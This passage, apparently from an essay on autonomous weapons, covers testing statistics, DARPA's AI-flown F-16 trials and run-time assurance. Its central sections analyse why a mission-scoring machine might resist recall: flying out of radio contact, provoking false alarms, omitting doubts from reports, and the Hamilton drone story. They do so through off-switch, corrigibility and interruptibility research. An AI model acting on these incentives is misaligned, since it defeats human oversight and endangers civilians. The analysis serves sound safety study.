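| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 820 years |

A single failure during testing increases the number of trials needed. Testers who see one failure need about 47,400 trials in total to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Whether a rate of 1 in 100 is good enough depends on the type of failure. It would be excellent if the failures were aircraft returning without finding the launcher, but if they were strikes on vehicles full of civilians, a force that flew 1,000 missions could destroy ten such vehicles.

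Trial results also apply only to the version that was flown. After a material update, testers may have to repeat all the trials. With hand-written rules, engineers can sometimes show that a change to one part cannot affect the choice of targets. Retraining a neural network changes many of its parameters at once, so engineers have much less reason to assume that the old results still hold.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, but 300 flights against the same lorry on the same range are closer to one trial than to 300. It also assumes that testers recognise failures and, most importantly, that the tests resemble combat. UNIDIR (2021) cautions that autonomous systems may not perform in real use as they did in testing.

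The last assumption is especially doubtful in war, because an enemy looks for the situations in which a weapon fails and then creates more of them. A disguise that fools the aircraft might appear in only one test scene out of 10,000. If the enemy discovers that it works, every launcher could have it within weeks, and the failure rate could rise from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 100%.

Trials are cheaper to run in simulation, but someone then has to test the simulation itself. According to the ICRC, simulations generally can't replicate the real world even for simple tasks, and their designers must know all the critical scenarios to include them.

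Limits on use help more. *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (Davidovic and Regan, 2023) recommends testing a weapon throughout its life and fielding it gradually, within clearly defined operational envelopes, the conditions in which a force may use it. If the envelope fixes ten of the thirty features, by allowing only daylight, dry weather, open country and so on, just over a million combinations remain out of a billion. In exchange, the force gives up some of the adaptability it wanted.

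Some failures will remain that nobody could have described beforehand, however large the test. This makes it harder to decide whether a commander can be held responsible for an attack he could not have foreseen. Spazian and colleagues point out that all autonomous systems fail in some way, and that knowing this may itself be a reason to anticipate harm.

### Predictable to the commander, unpredictable to the enemy

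Engineers in most fields want a machine to be as predictable as possible, but in war, whatever makes it easy for its commander to predict may also help the enemy.

Suppose the aircraft can reach the launcher through a north valley or a south valley, and the enemy has one anti-aircraft battery, which can cover only one valley.

| | Battery in the north valley | Battery in the south valley |
|---|---|---|
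| Aircraft fly north | Aircraft lost | Aircraft get through |
| Aircraft fly south | Aircraft get through | Aircraft lost |

If the aircraft always fly north, the enemy will learn this and put the battery there. If they fly north 70 per cent of the time, the enemy will still put it there, and the aircraft will get through only 30 per cent of the time. If they choose the route by tossing a fair coin, they will get through half the time wherever the battery is, and no other rule guarantees them as much. Because the best strategy is random, the commander can't deduce the route either.

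If a choice can be made before take-off, the commander can keep it unpredictable to the enemy while letting friendly forces know it. The commander tosses a coin to choose between two valleys, loads the result into the aircraft and tells the friendly patrol which valley to avoid. The enemy still has only an even chance of guessing the valley. This method doesn't work for choices the aircraft make in flight after losing contact. The commander then knows only which choices are permitted, so the patrol has to avoid both valleys.

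Adaptability alone doesn't stop an enemy from predicting what a system will do. Software that always responds to the same situation in the same way may look unpredictable to its own commander, who doesn't know which situation it will meet. But an enemy who captures an aircraft can test its software in thousands of situations and then set up one where the response is known. Adding randomness would defeat this, but it would also give testers more behaviour to cover. A commander might accept a random choice of route, but nobody would accept randomness in deciding whether a lorry is carrying wounded soldiers.

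### Learned flying in a real fighter

Air combat rewards surprise, and it has provided an unusually well-documented test of learned behaviour in a real aircraft. The test was part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme's AI pilots went from dogfights between simulated F-16s to flying the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 used for testing, in less than three years. The first flights took place in December 2022. Kohler (2024) explains in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the risk and the lack of independent control had previously kept machine learning out of such work.

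The team made the tests more dangerous in stages. The AI first flew defensive manoeuvres against a crewed F-16, then nose-to-nose attacks in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI with a switch throughout the tests. A Pentagon summary quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) says the AI had to stay within the aircraft's limits, avoid collisions, obey the rules for combat training, and respect weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. According to the summary, the team tested the AI "in advance of formal verification methods", so it relied on tests without formal proof that the AI would meet these requirements.

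The safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights, and DARPA said the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight (Breaking Defense, 2024). It is less clear how well the AI fought, because officials declined to tell Defense News how often it had beaten the human pilot. They said the purpose was to show that they could test such software safely.

The programme made 21 flights. Even if the same system had flown all of them without a failure, that record would be compatible with a failure rate of about 13 per cent. But the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software along the way, sometimes revising it within a day or loading a new version in mid-air. That was a sensible way to develop an AI pilot, but it means the flights can't be combined to give a failure rate for any one version. I-Connect007's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation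 to Live Flight* reports that the team also found some differences between the live flights and the simulations, though the team called them unsurprising and not a major problem. The opponent was always a known F-16, so the dogfights give no evidence about whether the system could pick out a launcher among lorries.

The work has since moved to standard F-16s, which DARPA and the Air Force have converted so that a pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of them. The next programme will test AI-flown aircraft in groups and in fights beyond visual range, where interaction between machines matters more. Its manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust combat AI in the confusion of war.

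### A simple controller as a safeguard

The X-62A had pilots aboard to take over if the AI went wrong, but the aircraft in the launcher mission are uncrewed. Engineers can give part of the pilots' job to a second, much simpler controller, an approach they call *run-time assurance*.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an example of this design. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the plane fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled it level and pulled it up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The controller that failed was a human, but the design works the same way for an AI. A monitor tracks the aircraft and the commands it receives, and passes on the commands as long as they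 are safe. When the aircraft nears a limit, a backup controller takes over.

The monitor has to act well before the machine reaches the limit, because a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour can no longer avoid hitting it. Engineers therefore look for the *safe set*, the situations from which the backup controller can keep the machine within the limit from then on. A car with speed *v* and steady braking *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second with braking of 8 metres per second squared. The backup has to brake before the gap shrinks to 25 metres, even if the main controller calculates that the car will almost certainly turn in time.

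If the engineers have done this correctly, the guarantee holds whatever the main controller does, whether that controller is a human, a neural network, or a newly updated version of the network. The engineers don't need to verify the backup again each time the main controller changes, so they avoid repeated testing for this one limit.

The guarantee depends on a good model of the aircraft and its surroundings. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it becomes invalid if the real aircraft departs significantly from the model, although engineers can allow for a bounded amount of error. The monitor also needs accurate measurements and a safe manoeuvre to fall back on. An aeroplane can't stop as a car can, so its backup might fly in a safe circle. Someone also has to verify the monitor and the backup, which is feasible only because they are simple. The guarantee covers only safety, so aircraft that are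 certain never to collide may still fail to find the launcher.

A limit on flight is much easier to state than a limit on the choice of target. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart. A monitor can check this by comparing the measured distance with a number, and it can check rules about height, the edge of the search area or the 18:00 deadline in the same way. The engagement zones and avenues of fire in the ACE tests were also largely geometric. But no instrument measures whether a lorry is a missile launcher or whether its crew is surrendering. A monitor that enforced "attack only the launcher" would itself have to recognise the launcher, so it would be about as complex and as hard to verify as the software it was meant to check.

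The backup action is usually easy because the aircraft can hold fire, although a ship's gun facing an incoming missile doesn't have that option. Engineers lack a dependable signal for when the aircraft should do so. They can use measurable substitutes, such as a ban on firing within 500 metres of any house on the map or a maximum number of shots. These would prevent some wrongful attacks, but they wouldn't protect an ambulance on an open road inside the search area.

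### Can varied methods give predictable results?

Defenders of adaptable systems can reply that commanders care about results. A taxi driver who changes route to avoid traffic is harder to track than a bus, but more likely to arrive on time. Similarly, aircraft that follow signs of the launcher may be hard to track but still find it more reliably than aircraft flying a fixed pattern. In line with this reply, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes predicting indicators such as a system's performance and safety, which doesn't require predicting every action. If testers could predict well enough where a system would do badly, commanders could avoid using it there.

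The reply is right about some results. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the two kinds of search turn out as follows.

| Result of 100 missions | Fixed search | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher destroyed, nothing else hit | 50 | 90 |
| Launcher escapes, nothing else hit | 50 | 7 |
| Something else hit | 0 | 3 |

With the fixed search, a commander can predict whether the convoy can set out at 18:00 no better than by tossing a coin, while with the adaptive search he can say yes and be right nine times in ten. But his legal judgement before the attack depends on what else the aircraft might hit. The fixed search is more predictable in this respect, because the aircraft flies only over a road he has studied. With the adaptive search, the aircraft will hit something else three times in 100, and he can't say where or what.

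The table's zero for the fixed search is generous, since those aircraft could also mistake a crane lorry for the launcher. Some kinds of adaptability would reduce that risk. An aircraft that takes a second look when the light is poor is harder to track than one that doesn't, but it should make fewer mistakes. So the reply works for methods that do little harm in themselves, such as searching, looking again or choosing among safe routes. It is much weaker where the method includes deciding what to shoot at. It also depends on knowing that the figure of 90 will hold in combat, and the evidence for that comes from the same kind of testing, with the same assumptions.

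The ICRC compares a system that learns by trial and error to a drop of water landing on a mountain of unknown shape. An observer can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not which path it will take or what will happen on the way. Predicting only the end result isn't enough for the launcher mission, because the launcher is not the only thing in the search area.

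## Why might a machine with a mission resist being stopped?

A commander who can't foresee everything the aircraft will do can still have a supervisor watch them and call them off. But this safeguard works only if the aircraft do nothing to get round it. The argument that they might is based on scores, and it doesn't assume the aircraft are frightened, angry or conscious.

### What a recall costs

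Suppose the software for the launcher mission picks whatever plan has the highest chance of destroying the launcher by 18:00, and takes nothing else into account. If nobody interferes, the aircraft succeed 90 per cent of the time. There is a 10 per cent chance that the supervisor will recall them before they fire, so their overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. A plan that made a recall impossible would raise this by 9 percentage points, back to 90 per cent. The software would therefore favour such a plan, although nobody programmed it to prevent recalls.

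The software would choose to fly behind a ridge, out of radio contact, even if that made the launcher harder to find, as long as the chance of success there stayed above 81 per cent. A lower chance of recall shrinks the advantage of preventing it but doesn't remove it. If the supervisor recalled one mission in 1,000, preventing the recall would be worth only 0.09 of a point, but that is enough to decide between two otherwise equal routes.

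AI researchers call avoiding shutdown an instrumental goal, meaning that a machine pursues it because it helps achieve another goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine doesn't need to value its own survival. A loitering munition blows itself up when it hits the launcher, yet it would gain the same 9 points by avoiding a recall.

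The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the machine has no goal besides its mission. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a machine may have many goals, perhaps including respect for what people want, and that avoiding shutdown can serve one goal while damaging others. The incentive to resist therefore depends on everything that counts toward the machine's score. This objection is less reassuring for weapons than for general-purpose assistants, because an armed force might well train a weapon's software on little besides whether the weapon hit its target.

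### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The drone in Colonel Hamilton's story followed the same logic when it killed its operator and then destroyed the control tower. Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations at the time, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. He used the past tense and described how "we" had trained the system, so people understandably believed him.

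The scenario was a thought experiment, not a test. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators in a simulation* records that the society added a correction to its website on 2 June. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”*, Hamilton said the idea came from outside the military. He still considered the outcome plausible.

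The story could happen only if the drone's software earned points for strikes the operator had vetoed, could fire on its own side, and had worked out that the veto came from the operator and travelled through the tower. The War Zone asked why the drone's designers would only have deducted points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks, for instance with geographic limits. Wood adds that a drone that fired on its operator in testing would fail the Pentagon's review, and that finding such behaviour is one of the main reasons for testing.

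Both replies work well against an attack on a control tower, which nobody could miss, but less well against quieter ways of avoiding a veto. Aircraft routinely fly behind ridges to hide from enemy radar, so a tester who saw the launcher aircraft do it would have trouble telling whether they were also avoiding a recall.

A penalty for killing the operator doesn't help in the story, because the score still favours blocking the veto by some other means.

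### Paying the machine to accept a recall

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) stated the problem mathematically. By their definition, a corrigible system must accept correction and preferably assist it, and must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should tend to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and it must preserve its programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

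They reject penalties for bad behaviour as a general solution, for much the same reason that the penalty fails in Hamilton's story. A machine penalised for deception still has a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the programmers' definition doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would prefer a machine that has no reason to resist.

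Soares and colleagues prove that giving a machine a fixed number of points for shutting down when someone presses the button can leave it with a reason to prevent the press, or give it a reason to cause one. Suppose destroying the launcher scores 100 points. Aircraft with a 90 per cent chance of success then expect 90 points if nobody recalls them, so they have a reason to prevent a recall that scores less than 90 and to provoke one that scores more.

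| Points for obeying a recall | Effect on the aircraft's expected score | Behaviour the score favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A recall costs 90 points | Preventing a recall |
| 90 | A recall makes no difference | Neither preventing nor provoking one |
| 100 | A recall gains 10 points | Provoking a recall |

The last row may be the most dangerous. An aircraft that can't recall itself could get the points by doing something alarming, such as diving towards a village, until the supervisor called it back. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) nevertheless proposes building AI whose goal is to be shut down, on the grounds that such a system would turn itself off and harm nobody if it escaped human control. Goldstein considers the incentive to manipulate people less serious than it looks, but that is harder to accept for a machine carrying missiles, because it can easily alarm people.

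The payment of 90 in the middle row is correct only at take-off. Once the aircraft have the launcher in their sights, their chance of success may be 99 per cent, and a payment of 90 is too low. Stuart Armstrong's technique of *utility indifference* adjusts the payment as the situation changes. His paper *Utility indifference* (2010) starts from an AI that people have wired with explosives, with someone holding the detonator. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator unless it is indifferent to the explosion.

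In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the machine takes an action *a*, the programmers press the button or don't, and the machine then acts again. It has a normal score *N* for its task and a shutdown score *S*. Its total score *U* is:

- *U* = *N*, if nobody presses the button
- *U* = *S* + *f*(*a*), if somebody does

The correction *f*(*a*) is the machine's expected value of *N* if nobody presses the button, minus its expected value of *S* if somebody does. The machine's expected total is therefore the same either way. Aircraft with a 99 per cent chance of success have an expected score of 99 points if recalled, and aircraft with a fuel leak and a 40 per cent chance have an expected score of 40. They have no reason to give up even a small part of their score to change the chance of a recall. They still obey a recall, because the correction is already fixed when they choose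 how to respond.

This solves the original problem but creates two others. First, the machine won't try to keep its own shutdown working. Suppose each aircraft can release small scout drones, and giving the scouts a recall function would lower the chance of success by 0.1 of a percentage point. The aircraft would leave the function out. Scouts that ignored a recall would lower the shutdown score, but the correction would rise by the same amount and cancel the loss. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however little the recall function reduces the chance of success and however bad the result of omitting it. The aircraft would leave a damaged radio receiver unrepaired for the same reason.

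The machine also has a reason to press its own button when things go badly. In the paper's example, a coin toss earns the machine 10 points for heads and none for tails, so watching the toss gives it an expected 5 points. The machine can instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then always means heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The correction gives the machine the same 10 points when the arm presses the button, so it builds the arm to get 10 either way. The launcher aircraft could likewise send the supervisor a false alarm whenever the launcher escaped, and collect the points for a success.

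Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the machine's neglect of its shutdown equipment, because the balancing itself causes it. They also noted that a safe shutdown is hard to define. A machine operating heavy equipment may endanger people if it stops immediately, and an aircraft that switched off in flight would crash.

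### Learning to avoid the supervisor

A machine can learn to avoid recalls without any concept of a supervisor. Suppose the launcher aircraft train in simulation and can search through either of two valleys. The north valley has radio coverage, and the supervisor recalls one flight in ten there. The south valley has no coverage, so recalls can't reach the aircraft. If the aircraft would find the launcher on 90 per cent of uninterrupted flights through either valley, recalls reduce the success rate in the north valley to 81 per cent. After enough flights, the software will favour the south valley, just as it would if bad weather had stopped one northern flight in ten.

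Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot gets no reward on those trips, so it learns to stay indoors, an unintended effect of shutdowns that were only meant to keep it dry.

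Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the machine learn as if no one would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so can depend on how it learns. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, many programs estimate how much future reward each action leads to. Q-learning makes this estimate as if the program will take the best available action next, even if an operator has just forced it to do something else. It would therefore keep rating the north valley at 90. Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, including a forced return to base, and would lower the rating to 81. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa becomes so if it instead uses the action the program would have chosen without the interruption.

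The proofs for these methods assume a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other, in which the program keeps trying every action forever. An aircraft that can crash doesn't meet these assumptions, because after a crash it can't go back and try again. A further proof covers a much wider range of environments, but only for an idealised learner. The research left open whether the same is possible for policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly. Developers now use methods of this kind to train language models.

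They also assume that the designers have given the machine the right reward and that the operator's override works. Their result is about what the machine learns from past interruptions, so it doesn't rule out a machine that understands the override and plans to disable it.

Learning to ignore interruptions can leave a machine unprepared for them. An aircraft that plans as if it will never be recalled has no reason to keep enough fuel for a recall. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that a machine should prepare for an interruption scheduled in advance, and they suggest this may need a completely different solution.

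### A machine that has a reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a different approach, in which a recall gives the machine useful information. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose a strike is worth +10 if it is right and −30 if it is wrong, and the aircraft calculate an 80 per cent chance that it is right. Firing at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the aircraft defer to a supervisor who never makes a mistake, only the right strikes go ahead, so deferring has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Aircraft whose objective is the best result for the supervisor will therefore wait.

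The result changes if the supervisor can make mistakes and the machine is very confident in its own judgement. The last column of the table assumes that the supervisor decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time, whether the strike is good or bad.

| Machine's confidence that the strike is right | Act at once | Defer to a faultless supervisor | Defer to a supervisor who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
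| 80% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 7.30 |
| 90% | 6.0 | 9.0 | 8.40 |
| 95% | 8.0 | 9.5 | 8.95 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.39 |

Deferring to a faultless supervisor is never worse than acting alone, however confident the machine is. With the fallible supervisor, acting alone becomes better once the machine's confidence passes about 98.3 per cent. At 99 per cent, the supervisor's vetoes of bad strikes gain 0.285 (0.01 × 0.95 × 30), while mistaken vetoes of good strikes lose 0.495 (0.99 × 0.05 × 10). If the supervisor's error rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent, the threshold falls to about 92.3 per cent. A tired or badly informed supervisor therefore gives the machine a reason to act alone at lower confidence.

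Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic supervisor, who makes most mistakes when little is at stake. They describe the machine's belief about the value of acting as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring, Δ, is then:

Δ = σ² × *R* − |μ| × *C*

Here *R* measures how strongly the supervisor's approval depends on whether the action is actually good, and *C* is the chance that the supervisor overrules the machine's best guess. The part with σ² is the value of what the machine can learn from the supervisor, and the other part is what it would lose if vetoes were random. As the machine becomes certain, σ shrinks towards zero and only the loss remains, so the machine has no incentive to accept a veto. Sometimes people want this. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not have a big red off switch within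 the toddler's reach.

Designers could keep the machine deferential by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but this would reduce its performance. In the paper's calculations, the machine generates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grows when it has more actions to choose from, as an adaptable weapon does.

The model also assumes that the machine can learn more only from the supervisor's decision. The paper notes that if there are other sources of information, the machine might disable its off switch, find out more for itself, and then decide. For the aircraft, this could mean flying out of contact for a closer look at the lorry.

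In a later model, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends a signal, and the machine uses it to estimate the human's preferences. Here too, a machine facing a fully rational human never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences, and it may disable the switch even then. The model covers a single exchange, while a supervisor and a swarm may exchange messages for hours.

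### Confident and wrong

All the figures in the off-switch table depend on the machine's confidence, which may be mistaken. Suppose the aircraft are 99 per cent sure that a strike is right, but the lorry is a good decoy and strikes on such lorries are right only 60 per cent of the time. By the aircraft's calculation, acting is worth 9.6 and deferring 9.39, so they act. At the true rate of 60 per cent, acting is worth −6, while deferring to the same fallible supervisor would be worth 5.1.

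Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises a related objection to the whole approach, which belongs to a wider framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The favourable theorems assume that the machine starts with a correct description of what the human might want. In Carey's example, the machine has a 10 per cent chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward function. In half of those cases the error leads to a loss of 50 points, so the human loses an average of 2.5 points per game to the error, while the most anyone can gain is 2. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that obeying it would be a mistake. Further observation doesn't reliably correct the error either, because the machine uses the faulty description to interpret everything it sees.

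Carey argues that people need an off switch mainly when everything else has failed. If obedience depends on the machine having the right beliefs about human values, the switch may fail when those beliefs are wrong. He prefers to rely on one small, verified module that shuts the machine down on command, like the simple backup controllers in run-time assurance. In his example, hard-coding obedience raises the value of the game from below zero to 0.9.

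But hard-coding controls only what the machine does when the order arrives. When Carey gives the faulty machine a way to avoid situations in which the button works, the machine uses it and the losses return. For the launcher aircraft, this would mean software that always turns back when it receives a recall but chooses routes where it cannot receive one. A safeguard against this would also have to restrict where the aircraft can fly and stop them from changing their own radios.

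### No preference about when the mission ends

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to identify which machines will leave a shutdown button alone. Thorstad sets out Thornley's main result, published in 2024. A machine can prevent someone from pressing the button, leave the button alone, or get it pressed. Thornley assumes that the machine's preferences don't change with the list of options, and that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. He also assumes that it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, treats equally good outcomes as interchangeable within a gamble, plans by working backwards from its later choices, and has no objection to tampering with the button in itself.

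Under these assumptions, a machine that prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed reliably prevents the press, and one with the opposite preference reliably causes it. An engineer who wants a machine that does neither has to give up one of the assumptions or build a machine that has no preference between the two outcomes.

Utility indifference is meant to remove the preference by making the outcomes exactly equal in value to the machine, but a small difference is enough to create a new one. Someone indifferent between two jobs will choose one if its pay rises by a pound. In one of Carey's examples, a machine with a simple form of utility indifference avoids its off switch as soon as doing so earns a trivial reward.

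Thornley proposes giving machines incomplete preferences. Someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music usually still can't when the law salary rises by a pound. If they had considered the two careers equally good, the extra pound would have made them prefer law. Thornley would train a machine to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. If a mission ended at 17:40, the aircraft sent to destroy the launcher would prefer that it ended in success. But they would have no preference between a mission that ends at 17:40 because of a recall and one that continues until 18:00, so they would have no reason to prevent the recall.

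Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested a version of this in 2026, in work that Thorstad describes. They trained programs in small grid worlds, where a program moves around, collects coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The reward favoured programs that varied how long the game lasted. The programs learned to choose almost evenly between the possible lengths, and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

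Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes the programs worse at their task. In his example, a game lasts two moves, or five if the program presses the button, and the longer game lets it collect more coins. An ordinary program learns to press the button, but a neutral one presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Aircraft with the same neutrality might go home at 17:20 as readily as at 18:00, even if the launcher usually comes out of hiding at 17:50. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. Collecting coins on a grid is also very different from hunting a launcher.

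Thorstad doubts that such a sacrifice is necessary. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to, so its preference depends on whether he has given the order. A request to shut down may likewise change what a machine expects to happen if it carries on, and a machine that cares about human wishes has a further reason to comply. The off-switch game relies on similar reasoning, so Carey's objection to it applies here too.

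Thorstad is also writing about machines that might destroy humanity, and he asks only whether they would ignore an emphatic warning. But a commander needs the aircraft to obey a recall even when the reason is minor, such as saving munitions, and when nobody has time to explain it.

### Putting obedience first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the earlier negative results to machines that see only part of their situation and can switch off, tamper with their own controls, or cause a catastrophe. Whatever single score engineers choose for such a machine to maximise, there is some situation in which it fails at least one of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for shutdown. This doesn't mean that every machine resists being stopped.

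The proposed remedy is to use several scores in strict order of priority. The machine compares plans first by their safety scores, and considers the task only when choosing among plans that pass. This should appeal to armed forces, because a better chance of hitting the launcher could never outweigh disobeying a recall.

Strict priority for shutdown can also make a machine less useful. Soares and colleagues warned that a machine told to preserve its ability to shut down "at all costs" might use up resources repeatedly checking that it still could. If the aircraft's first score measured how reliably a recall could reach them, they would never fly behind a hill or into jamming, where armed forces most want autonomy. The engineers could instead forbid the aircraft to lose contact on purpose but let them continue if the enemy cuts it. The software would then have to judge whether the mission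 requires a route that loses contact, and that judgment is harder to verify than a measurement of signal strength.

### Which weapons does the argument apply to?

Defenders of today's autonomous weapons can reply that these machines pursue no open-ended goals. Neither a Phalanx gun nor a Harpy drone compares plans for keeping its operators from interfering, and Soares and colleagues say that simple agents are easy to program to shut down. The difficulty begins when a machine can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or manipulating the people who might use it.

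The reply is right about the Phalanx and the Harpy, but a machine doesn't need an open-ended goal to have an incentive to resist being stopped. The launcher mission ends at 18:00, and avoiding a recall is still worth 9 percentage points. A deadline limits how elaborate the resistance can become, because a plan that takes a week would be useless, but it doesn't remove the incentive. The incentive arises when software chooses actions by their expected score, or has learned them from a score, and some of those actions affect whether a stop order works.

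| System | How it chooses what to do | How it could affect a recall | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx or Harpy | Follows fixed rules about targets | It has no such choice | No |
| Planner that picks the route most likely to succeed | Compares routes | By choosing one out of radio range | Yes, but only to routes |
| Controller trained by trial and error | Repeats what scored well | By repeating habits that led to fewer recalls | Yes, if recalls lowered its score in training |
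| Language model directing several aircraft | Reasons about the situation and writes orders | Through routes, software settings and reports to the supervisor | Yes, with the most options |

Engineers can deal with the route planner fairly easily by counting a recalled mission as neither success nor failure or, where the mission allows, by ruling out routes without radio contact. The trained controller is harder to check. Its developers may have trained it to accept recalls, but only in the situations they thought of.

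In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar studied whether a trained machine would avoid shutdown, assuming that it was equally likely to have learned any scoring rule that fits its training. They constructed unfamiliar situations in which most such rules favour avoiding shutdown, because continuing to run can lead to many outcomes and shutdown leads to only one. Thorstad calls the assumption of equal likelihood implausible. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one. He is probably right that training carries over to similar cases. But an enemy tries to make combat as different from training as possible, so good behaviour in testing is weaker evidence of how a weapon will behave in use than of how an office assistant will.

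The language model could avoid a recall without disobeying anyone. If it reported the lorry as a launcher and left out its doubts, the supervisor would have no reason to intervene. Thorstad's point about multiple goals is strongest here, because developers train these models to follow instructions and respect people's wishes as well as to complete tasks. Even so, some models have kept working after a shutdown notice in experiments. Simple weapons have narrower objectives than general models but far fewer ways to resist. An armed force could combine a narrow objective with many ways to resist by training a general model hard on mission success alone, in simulations that count every recall as a failure.

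## Can a human stop the system in time, and for good reason?

Suppose the four aircraft hunting the launcher have no incentive to resist being stopped and will turn back as soon as they receive a recall. The recall still has to get through enemy jamming and reach them before they fire, and the supervisor has to be right to send it. Any of these conditions can fail even when the aircraft work as designed.

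### Getting a recall through jamming

A jammer drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a nearby jammer has a large advantage. If the supervisor's transmitter is 40 kilometres from an aircraft and an enemy jammer of equal power is 4 kilometres away, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger. Because the aircraft flies towards the enemy, the link tends to be worst when it is about to fire. Jamming is a reason to make aircraft autonomous, but it also prevents the supervisor from calling them off.

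However, a recall is much easier to get past a jammer than remote control is. A remote pilot needs live video, which might take two million bits a second. A recall could fit into 100 bits, sent over ten seconds. At ten bits a second, a transmitter of the same power puts 200,000 times as much energy into each bit, which in principle outweighs the jammer's hundredfold advantage. So aircraft that nobody could fly remotely might still receive a recall if their designers gave them a receiver for slow messages.

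The supervisor also has to know when to send a stop command. Headquarters will hear by other means that the convoy has turned back. But only the aircraft's pictures can show the supervisor whether the lorry it is targeting is the launcher or a crane, and those pictures need the fast link that the jammer has cut. Under jamming, a supervisor may be able to call off the mission but unable to tell that an aircraft has picked the wrong lorry.

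Militaries can get around jamming without autonomy. By 2025 both armies in Ukraine were flying attack drones on a thin fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone and gives the pilot a clear picture and full control until impact. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it would be a poor way to control four aircraft searching a wide area together.

### What the aircraft do when they lose contact

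Designers have to choose a default action for aircraft that lose contact. The table compares four defaults in the launcher mission.

| Default action | If headquarters still wants the strike | If headquarters wants to call it off | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The aircraft can still destroy the launcher by 18:00. | They attack anyway. | Little, because jamming no longer protects the launcher. |
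| Loiter without firing | The launcher survives while the jamming lasts. | There is no attack unless contact returns and the recall fails. | A delay, perhaps past 18:00, with the aircraft circling in view. |
| Return to base | The launcher survives. | There is no attack. | The end of the mission. |
| Self-destruct | The launcher survives and the force loses four aircraft. | There is no attack, but wreckage may fall on people. | The end of the mission and of the aircraft. |

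Self-destruction looks foolish in this table, but it does keep the enemy from capturing an aircraft and studying its software.

Ukraine has used the first default in at least one operation. After its drones attacked Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, the Ukrainian security service said that some had lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a pre-planned route. Continuing is easier to justify when the targets are bombers parked on an airfield, because they are easy to recognise, there is little else nearby to hit by mistake, and news that would make a commander call off the attack is unlikely to arrive in the last few minutes.

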